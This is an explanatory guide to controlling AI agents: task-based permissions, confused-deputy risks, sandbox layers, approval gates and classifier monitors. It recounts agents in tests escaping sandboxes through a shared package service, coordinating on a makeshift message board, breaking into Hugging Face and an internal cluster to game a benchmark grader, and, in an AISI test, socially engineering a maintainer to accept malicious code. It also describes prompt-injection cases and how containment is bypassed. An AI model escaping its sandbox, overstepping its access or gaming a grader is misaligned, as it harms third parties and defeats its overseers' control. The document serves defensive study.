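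A company can also find out by experiment which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task once with all the permissions that its instructions request, then again with one permission removed. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The instructions stay the same in both runs, so any difference in the results comes from the removed permission. This is too slow for every request, but it suits jobs that an agent repeats many times.

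Predicting permissions works badly when a task grows. Noyan gives the example of an agent that is investigating a fault and at first needs only the fault report. The report leads to the code, and the agent must then run the code to reproduce the fault. A system that sets permissions from the original request alone must either interrupt this work or grant everything at the start, which largely brings back role-based access.

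### Changing permissions during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts an agent's permissions while the agent works. The system intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules about tool names and the details of the call, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then determines whether each change would narrow or widen the agent's access. Changes that narrow access take effect at once, while those that widen it need approval.

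Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the language model proposes access to the user's email and Slack. This proposal would widen the agent's access, so it needs approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules narrow automatically to allow messages only to that person. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the language model follows this instruction and proposes a rule for sending email, the rule can't take effect without approval.

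Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a second benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before and that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

The guarantee is narrower than these figures suggest. Progent can detect that a change would widen access, but not whether the user would want it. The genuine to-do list and the planted instruction both arrived by email, so whoever approves changes has to tell them apart. A company can set Progent to approve every change automatically, which removes the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses an earlier version of Progent, notes that it checks only tool calls, so an attacker could still get the agent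 to write something false in its reply.

MiniScope relies on permissions that online services already define. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. Each kind of access is called a scope, and one scope can include another. A scope for managing a calendar, for example, would include the narrower one for reading it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses these relationships between scopes to calculate the least access that the agent's plan requires.

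| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | A language model, from the user's request | The services' own OAuth scopes |
| What the rules limit | Tools and the details of each call | Scopes |
| When someone must approve | Before access widens | Before the plan gets its permissions |

With MiniScope, nobody has to write rules by hand or trust a language model to write them, but a scope is only as precise as the service makes it. If an email service offers one scope for sending messages, that scope can't restrict who receives them, whereas a Progent rule can.

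There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. An agent might find a delivery address in either the order database or the drivers' mailbox, and access to one doesn't include access to the other. MiniScope settles this by assigning each permission a cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Someone at the company still has to decide whether the database or the mailbox is more sensitive.

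### The confused deputy

The procurement agent in the Five Eyes scenario was a confused deputy because an attacker used its authority through a compromised tool. An agent can also become a confused deputy without any hacking, when an employee asks it for something they couldn't get themselves.

*SudoBench* (2026) tests this in a fictional consulting firm. Six staff work for two clients, and each area of the firm's files has a list of who may open it. Suppose a contractor on one client's project asks the firm's shared agent for a document from the other project. The contractor isn't allowed to open the document, but the agent can because it also works for the head of strategy. If the agent shares it, the contractor gets the document even though every system applied its rules correctly.

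The benchmark contains 135 pairs of scenarios covering this and related failures. In *SudoBench*, both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the access rules differ, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. A model that always complies or always refuses therefore fails every pair. The software that runs current agents doesn't give the model information about who is allowed what, so the model can't tell the two scenarios apart. *SudoBench* concludes that this software should enforce the refusals that a program can check, and that models need training to fail less often on authorised requests.

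To fix this, the system that holds the document should check both the agent's permissions and the requester's, and allow only what both permit. The contractor would then get no more through the agent than by opening the files directly. The task token has to record the person as well as the agent, because if the agent presents only its own credential, the file system can't distinguish the contractor's request from the head of strategy's.

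Some agents run on a schedule and not on behalf of a particular person. Noyan suggests treating such an agent as a service with its own fixed limits. Checking the requester's permissions also doesn't help when the attacker is someone else. If the head of strategy asks for a summary of a document that contains planted instructions, the agent is acting for someone who is allowed to open everything, so only the limits of the task can stop it from opening other files.

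### Permissions that combine badly

The grocer's agent needs to read customers' records and might also need to send email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they could let an attacker steal customer data by submitting a complaint that contains instructions to look up a customer and email the details to an outside address. OpenAI recommends testing permissions in combination as well as individually. It gives the example of a command line with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls elsewhere.

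Banning dangerous pairs of permissions does not protect the departments that need both, which are the ones at risk. Noyan tried such bans with three rules, one of which stopped any agent that could read the database from sending outside email. Four of the six departments needed both permissions for legitimate work, such as writing to auditors, so the rule exempted them. The other two had never had both permissions, so the rule never blocked anything.

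The other two rules removed web requests from agents that could read the database or uploaded files. When the task-based predictions were working, these rules had no effect, because the predictions never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Noyan then tested the rules without the predictions, as if an attacker had got past that layer. The rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions, and the agents had both only because their role did.

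Noyan proposes blocking the second permission only after an agent has used the first, but has not tested this. The grocer could more simply restrict each call, so that the agent can read only the open case and write only to the customer in that case. The agent could then have both permissions, and an attacker who opens a complaint would learn nothing about anyone else.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent summarises complaints in a shared case file, and a second reads the file and approves refunds. The first agent can't pay anyone, but whoever controls its summaries can influence the payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to find such connections before deployment. The company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their combined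 reach exceeds a threshold the company sets. It then assesses each agent as if it could also do whatever the agents further along the arrows can do.

This will often overstate the danger, since an arrow shows only that influence is possible. Parisel supports the theory with a worked example rather than a trial at a real company. Still, the approach would have flagged the procurement agent, whose permissions nobody reviewed together with those of the agents that trusted it.

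### From least privilege to least agency

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, but an agent can stay within those limits and still do something nobody wanted, such as renewing a document-signing subscription. Zenity's *The Permission Boundary Myth* proposes "least agency" as an additional principle, which limits what actions an agent may take on its own, in what order, under what conditions and with what oversight.

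For the grocer, least privilege determines whether the agent can use the refund tool. Least agency also limits how the agent uses it. The agent may pay a refund only in response to a complaint and after reading the order, and only once per order. An employee must decide unusual cases. Parisel's "least autonomy" is related but concerns what an agent could cause through other agents.

Zenity sells security products for agents, so it benefits from the idea that existing controls are insufficient. Much of least agency could also be written into a good permission, since a rule can include amounts, recipients and counts. The difference is that some limits depend on what has happened before, so a system that judges each call separately can't enforce them. *Trust Is Not a Score* makes this criticism of both Progent and MiniScope. A call can be permitted even though the evidence behind it is out of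 date, for example when an agent refunds an item that the driver has since delivered. To prevent this, the payment system would have to recheck the order just before paying.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used their access in ways nobody had intended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cyber security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had specifically instructed the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker).

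In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent broke out of its sandbox; the agents used a connection that AISI had opened for them.

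The access was much wider than the task required. Downloading tools requires some outside connection, but not the ability to open accounts and write to strangers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

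A short list of permitted websites might not have stopped the agent, because it submitted its malicious code on GitHub, where programmers also download many of their tools. To prevent this, AISI would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block posting there. Managing credentials carefully wouldn't have helped much either, because the agent created its own accounts. An organisation's access rules protect its own systems, but an agent that can reach a public website can do anything there that a stranger can.

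The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will misbehave. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in one sustained effort. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route. AISI says the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and it sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

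An ordinary company that opens the whole internet to an agent so that it can check delivery times is also granting far more access than the task needs, although the task is much less provocative and the filters are on. The incident shows that a capable model may use the extra access in ways its operators never considered and so couldn't have prohibited.

### What restriction costs

Refusing access by default stops some legitimate work. If the grocer's agent received 200 complaints a day and lacked the access it needed as often as Noyan's combined system did, 46 of them would go to an employee.

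*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how access restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents could contact only approved internet addresses, could change files only in a small area and had no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

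The restrictions affected the agents differently. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks but had the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna's costs rose least, but its success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%. Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights, which alone reduced Luna's success rate to 56.6%. A company that wants to know how a policy will affect success rates and costs therefore has to test it with the agent it plans to use.

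Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy forbade. These could account for up to 7.9 points of any agent's loss. The rest of the loss came from tasks that an agent could still have completed another way. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents seldom gave up early, and mostly kept trying until they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents encountered each one as an unexplained error. Progent gives the agent the reason for a blocked call so that it can try something else. OpenAI recommends that the people in charge also be able to see which limit stopped a task and what would justify an exception.

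Without such a route, employees may turn to unapproved tools or ask for a blanket exemption, which would again base the agent's access on role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues that developers should judge a permission system by its wrongful refusals and its burden on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

A company can measure wrongful refusals before they affect anyone. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps all the access its role allows and the system records each action it would have refused. After a few weeks, the grocer could see which refusals would have stopped real work and correct the rules before enforcing them. The rules don't block any actions during that time, so this makes sense only if the company could already tolerate the worst the agent could do with its role's access.

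## Running agents in sandboxes

Access rules do little to control programs on the agent's own machine. A coding agent runs many such programs, including test suites, installers and scripts it has just written. Often nobody reads this code before it runs, so the agent also needs a sandbox.

Installing an agent doesn't automatically sandbox it. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it, and a harness alone provides none.

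### Testing sandboxes and working sandboxes

A testing sandbox lets developers find out what an agent does before they release it. The files and customers can be fake, so the developers can in principle disconnect the sandbox from everything else and delete it afterwards. A working sandbox confines an agent while it does its job. The grocer's coding agent has to read the real website's code and deliver a real change, so its sandbox needs openings, and the sandbox's safety depends largely on what can pass through them.

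An agent in a testing sandbox is often more dangerous than a deployed one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training. Developers who want to measure the most harm a model could do also switch off its safeguards and set it tasks that reward harmful skills. They are also constantly tempted to add openings in the sandbox, because an agent without its usual tools can't show what it would do with them.

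### What each layer limits

A sandbox has several layers, which a company can set separately.

The file layer determines which folders a program can read and which it can change. The grocer's coding agent needs to change its own copy of the website's code and read the programming tools on the machine. It doesn't need the rest of the developer's home folder, where access keys are often stored in plain text. Write access needs as much care as read access, because some files run as programs later. If the agent could edit the script that runs whenever the developer opens a command line, the agent's code would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opened one, with all of the developer's permissions.

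The process layer limits what running programs can do to one another and to the machine. It can hide other programs from the agent's commands, withhold administrator rights, and cap memory and running time. Any program the agent starts inherits these limits. *Ring-0 by Default* found coding agents whose file tool refused a change that the command line then allowed. A sandbox prevents this because the operating system applies the same limit to both.

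The network layer usually blocks every outgoing connection except those that go through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an approved list. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. OpenAI considers any permission to read data, such as a rule that lets an agent analyse customer records, incomplete unless something also restricts where the data can go.

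Limits on file access and network access protect each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out every file it can read, and an agent with unrestricted write access might change the settings that restrict its network.

Credentials should stay outside the sandbox, in a separate service like the one that holds the grocer's passwords. That service can check each request to the code repository and add the credential before sending the request on. An agent following a planted instruction can still misuse the repository through this service, so the credential also needs narrow permissions.

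A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. A cautious harness without a sandbox has to ask the user before almost every command, since any command might do damage anywhere on the machine. A sandbox lets the harness run commands freely inside the boundary and ask only when something needs to cross it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of the tool. This figure measures interruptions rather than harm.

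Suppliers differ on whether they turn sandboxing on automatically. In late 2025, OpenAI's Codex by default blocked commands from accessing the network or changing files outside the project's folder, while Claude Code users had to turn its sandbox on. These defaults change between versions, so a company has to check the settings of the version it installs.

### Containers and virtual machines

Companies mostly build sandboxes out of containers or virtual machines. The two differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do.

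A container is a group of programs that the host machine's kernel isolates from other programs. They have their own files and view of the network, but they send their requests to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in the parts a container can reach may let a program inside take over the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware. The hypervisor usually exposes much less code to attack than a kernel does.

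| | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Its own |
| What an escape usually takes | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a careless setting |
| Running cost | Low | More memory and a slower start |
| Reasonable use | Code that the company wrote or reviewed | Code that an agent wrote or downloaded |

Virtual machines now add less overhead. A "micro" virtual machine leaves out what a short job doesn't need and starts in a fraction of a second.

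According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident discussed below, its research environment gave each run its own container. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine. The next day, OpenAI began requiring a micro virtual machine for every workload in that environment. Anyone who continues to use containers has to install kernel updates quickly, because these agents adapted a published attack to their own machine without help.

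Virtual machines are stronger but not escape-proof. OpenAI reported in October that when it had its strongest models attack its new containment that autumn, the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines.

### The coding agent and the planted instruction

OpenAI's coding agent example shows which protections come from the sandbox and which come from other controls. The repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code that the project would rely on) and to disable a security test. Suppose the model follows both instructions and the package is malicious.

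| What happens next | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to download the package from its publisher | The network layer, if the publisher's site isn't on the approved list |
| The package's installer searches the machine for access keys | The file layer, and the absence of credentials from the sandbox |
| The installer tries to send the private code to a stranger | The network layer |
| The agent adds the package to the project's list of dependencies | The repository's dependency policy |
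| The agent disables the security test | The repository's own rules |
| The agent tries to merge the change into the main code | The agent's credential, which allows proposals only |

The sandbox handles the first three events but not the others. Editing code is the agent's job, and the file layer can't distinguish good edits from bad ones, so the agent succeeds in disabling the security test inside the sandbox. The repository rejects the edit when the agent submits it. OpenAI describes this gap between an attempted action and its completed effect as the purpose of threat modelling. OpenAI also wants records of the attempt, which are useful because the planted text is still in the repository, where the next agent will read it.

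The download is harder to control than it looks in the table. Developers constantly need outside packages, so many companies run a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on. If the mirror supplies whatever anyone requests, the malicious package arrives from an approved address. The network layer checks the destination, so the mirror has to check the package itself. The mirror also has its own internet connection.

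### What a sandbox cannot contain

A perfect sandbox would still leave three routes to harm.

An agent can do damage with actions the company permits. If the grocer's agent may pay refunds, it can pay the wrong customer through the same connection it uses to pay the right one. An agent that can start an automated release, as in Goel's example, can change the live website without breaking out of its sandbox.

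The sandbox also can't take back data that the agent has read. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the sandbox has to allow a connection to them or the agent stops working, and the data reaches the supplier over that connection. Deleting the sandbox doesn't delete the supplier's copy. The contract governs what the supplier may keep and for how long.

A sandbox's limits no longer apply once someone takes the agent's code change, summary or spreadsheet out and uses it elsewhere. Code that the agent wrote on Monday can be running on the live website by Tuesday with a subtle flaw in it. A bad sales forecast might lead a grocer to order ten times too much milk, even though the agent never touched the ordering system. Only checking the output itself would help in these cases, and a reviewer who knows that the agent ran in a sandbox may be tempted to check less carefully.

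### Why each exception widens the boundary

The boundary of a sandbox includes everything reachable through its exceptions. If the sandbox can reach a package mirror, and the mirror can reach the internet, a single flaw in the mirror may be enough to give the agent internet access. The network layer will show no violation, since the agent contacted only an approved address.

The risk grows with the number of exceptions. Suppose a sandbox can reach ten internal services, each of which has its own internet connection and a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could find and use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service offers a way out is:

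1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The figures are invented, and real flaws aren't independent, because services often run on the same software. But a team can easily approve ten exceptions one at a time, each for a good reason, without anyone deciding to accept the total risk.

Shared services also connect sandboxes. If agents can write to a service as well as read from it, one agent can leave information there for the rest. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a way out. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will discover it. If that happens and the sandboxes are separate, probably only one agent gets out, but if it can leave notes on a shared service, the other 999 can use them to get out too.

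A company can remove much of this danger and still keep a shared service. It can block writes to the service, give each task its own copy, or load the packages in advance so that the service needs no outside connection while agents are running. All of these take more time or are less convenient, which is why exceptions tend to start out broad.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's agents also misbehaved that month, but over a connection the institute had opened for them.

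The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test also lacked the standing instructions and review systems that customers' agents have, and that the company's monitors of models' written reasoning did not cover the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

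The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal package service that connected to the internet to fetch software. Many of the sandboxes logged in to the service with the same credential.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it couldn't open, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the files through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service turned into a message board. The shared credential already allowed them to write there, so they didn't need a security flaw. By 26 May, partly with the help of the notes, agents had also found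 a flaw that gave them internet access.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not lead to a wider investigation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test using the package service | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
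| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the package service crash, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's identities | OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July connected its agents with the breach |

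In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet through a different flaw. The sandboxes still depended on a shared service with its own internet access, so the fix lasted only until the agents found another flaw in that service.

Part of the failure was organisational. The responders of 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know about the board or what it meant. Each group saw a different piece, such as odd agent behaviour, network scanning or a crashed server, and the last two look like routine IT problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly than the company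 does that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection as designed. The agent then went through the package service instead, and the isolation failed there.

### What the agents did outside, and why

Once online, agents in several separate tests concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers they needed. They found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and used them while also exploiting flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

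An agent also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to launch further attacks. Modal confirmed that the isolation between the customer's container and the rest of the platform had held. That protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face, because the application could still reach the internet.

By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the intrusion detection tool. That day, agents in another test, running on a different model, found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

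The agents were trying to cheat on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board. Most of them had already worked out the right answer from material online, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI notes that the intrusion did not raise their scores.

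Some agents found the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but this made little difference to the outcome. OpenAI was running a great many agents, and containment that relies on agents' restraint works only if every one of them holds back.

Later evidence fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing it that way. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story of 23 October, reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

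### New isolation, and a second failure

On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked the ExploitGym test altogether and cut off outgoing network access for the affected research environment. It later removed the package service from that environment, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

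OpenAI redesigned its sandbox on the assumption that some part of it will fail. High-risk code now runs in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. Neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to change these controls. OpenAI also extended the ban on internet access to indirect routes, the change that most directly addresses July's failure. In August it still let less risky research fetch live web pages in approved cases.

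A second escape followed in September, when an internal research model briefly used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. The new controls evidently hadn't covered everything. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and KSL reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Changes that engineers make for unrelated reasons can alter a sandbox's settings, so a sandbox that passed its tests may have an opening a month later.

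OpenAI then adopted a simpler rule. As its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out in November, frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. The rule makes training less convenient, because OpenAI has to collect in advance whatever the agents will need, but it removes the need to judge which live connections are safe.

Testing is still uncovering flaws. OpenAI's models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, as well as the escapes from virtual machines. KSL reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said in October that they had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It is better for OpenAI if testers find these flaws rather than a model in training, but so many have been found that it is hard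 to believe none are left.

### What this means for ordinary companies

Hardly any company runs agents like these. The grocer's coding agent is weaker, has its safeguards on and works on a website, not on a test that rewards breaking in. To measure how much the safeguards matter, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

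That result is reassuring, but the supplier ran the experiments itself and calls them preliminary. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some attacks. If unprotected agents attacked their surroundings in 10% of runs, to take an invented figure, protected ones would still do so in 0.1%, or one run in 1,000. The company also gets the benefit only if it uses the supplier's harness and instructions. A firm that builds its own harness, or runs an open model on its own servers, has to supply equivalent protection itself.

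The spreadsheet task from May is probably more relevant to the grocer than the break-in. Expired links, missing files and wrong passwords are common in offices, and an agent that runs into one may look for another way in. The spreadsheet agent was still in training and lacked a product's safeguards, so a finished product should do this much less often. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop. A company can also tell the agent whom to ask when it gets stuck, and send alerts about blocked connection attempts to someone who can stop the task. On 27 June, OpenAI's test continued even though the company had the alert and the correct explanation.

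How much isolation an agent needs depends on what it runs. The grocer's complaints agent runs no code of its own, so a virtual machine would add little, and the limits in the database and the payment system matter more. The coding agent runs software from strangers, so it should have a virtual machine with a short list of approved network destinations, no stored credentials, and a package mirror that it can read but not write to. An engineer can test most of this from inside the sandbox by trying to open an unapproved website, read a colleague's files, and leave a note that another task can find.

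These measures would not contain OpenAI's research model for long, but they would stop most mistakes and most planted instructions, which are what the grocer has to worry about at present. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Switching to a newer model puts a more capable agent inside the same sandbox, so the grocer should repeat the tests before the switch, even if its own settings stay the same.

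## Approving, monitoring and stopping an agent's actions

Access rules and sandboxes can't stop the grocer's agent from paying a refund that is within its limits but undeserved. So companies have someone check the riskier actions before they happen, and they monitor the agent closely enough to step in when a check fails.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a decision made outside the agent. Suppose a large order arrives spoiled and the agent, which can refund up to $100, requests a refund of $180. The payment system holds the request and notifies a supervisor, who approves or refuses it from their own account. The decision mustn't pass through the agent, because the agent could then report an approval the supervisor never gave and refund any amount.

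An agent should need a person's approval before it takes consequential actions, meaning ones that are costly, regulated or hard to reverse. OpenAI's enterprise guide includes production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. The need for approval should depend more on an action's effect than on the tool, because searching a ticketing system and changing its records carry different risks even though the agent uses the same service for both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to stop and refer the case to a person when the situation is uncertain. That helps when an agent is confused, but an agent following a planted instruction may show no sign of uncertainty. Important approval requirements should therefore depend on something the system carrying out the action can check, such as the amount of a payment.

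The reviewer needs to see what will happen if they approve an action. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A reviewer can judge "Refund $180 to the card that paid for this order, the customer's third refund this month" far more easily than "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" These details should come from the payment system and the order records, since an agent that has misunderstood a complaint will also summarise it wrongly.

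An approval should also expire, because the circumstances behind it can change. The supervisor's approval should cover one refund, of that amount, to that card, within the next few minutes. The Five Eyes agencies describe a scenario in which a customer support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, and an attacker later takes over a scheduling component connected to it. The agent still relies on the old "allow" decision, so the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones, and advises companies to re-evaluate the task after each approved exception.

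### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the grocer's agents send 400 requests a day for approval, and each takes 30 seconds to review:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

That is nearly half of someone's working day, and 30 seconds is barely enough to open the order and look at the photograph of the spoiled food. If only the riskiest 5% go to a person, the supervisor has 20 requests to review, which takes 10 minutes at 30 seconds each. Even at two minutes each, the review would take only 40 minutes.

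The saving depends on the rule that selects the 20. Suppose four of the 400 daily requests are harmful and the rule selects three of them. One harmful request then goes through unreviewed each day, however careful the supervisor is. An agent or an attacker can also evade a rule based on amount by requesting two $90 refunds instead of one $180 refund, so the rule should add up refunds by order and by customer.

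The grocer can check the rule by also reviewing a random sample of the requests that the rule didn't select. Reviewing ten of the other 380 would take five minutes a day. The sample would include the missed request only about once every 38 days, but without it the grocer might not learn of the problem until a customer or an accountant noticed.

### Enforced rules and advisory checks

A company can use fixed rules, a second AI model, or both to choose which requests go to a person. OpenAI's guide distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A payment threshold is enforced, because the payment system refuses anything above it. A model that reads a request and recommends sending it to a person is advisory. It can notice things that a threshold can't, such as a complaint that doesn't match the order, but it can also be wrong. OpenAI warns companies not to rely on advisory checks alone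 when an action must never go ahead without approval.

The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. Approvals from several similar models may provide less protection than they seem to, since the models can make the same mistakes.

Claude Code has a widely used system of this kind, called auto mode, in which a model replaces the human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version sorted actions. The agent could read files and edit files inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and a developer can see and undo the edits. Most other actions, including command-line instructions and web requests, went to a classifier, a model that allowed or blocked each one.

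The classifier first gave a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged an action, it evaluated the action again with written reasoning. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent had read. This kept the agent from arguing for a bad action and kept instructions planted in that material from reaching the classifier.

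Anthropic measured both kinds of error.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The overeager ones were 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

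The sample of 52 is small and contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It omits mistakes that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss more often.

The distinction between enforced and advisory controls is not always clear. In auto mode, the harness enforces the classifier's verdict, but that verdict is still a prediction, so OpenAI's warning applies to it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

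### How carefully people review

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, largely because it found that people were reviewing badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it introduced the feature. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to harmful requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each did a coding task, during which the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

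| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Commands blocked that the other allowed | 6 | 800 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Adding routine human review to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

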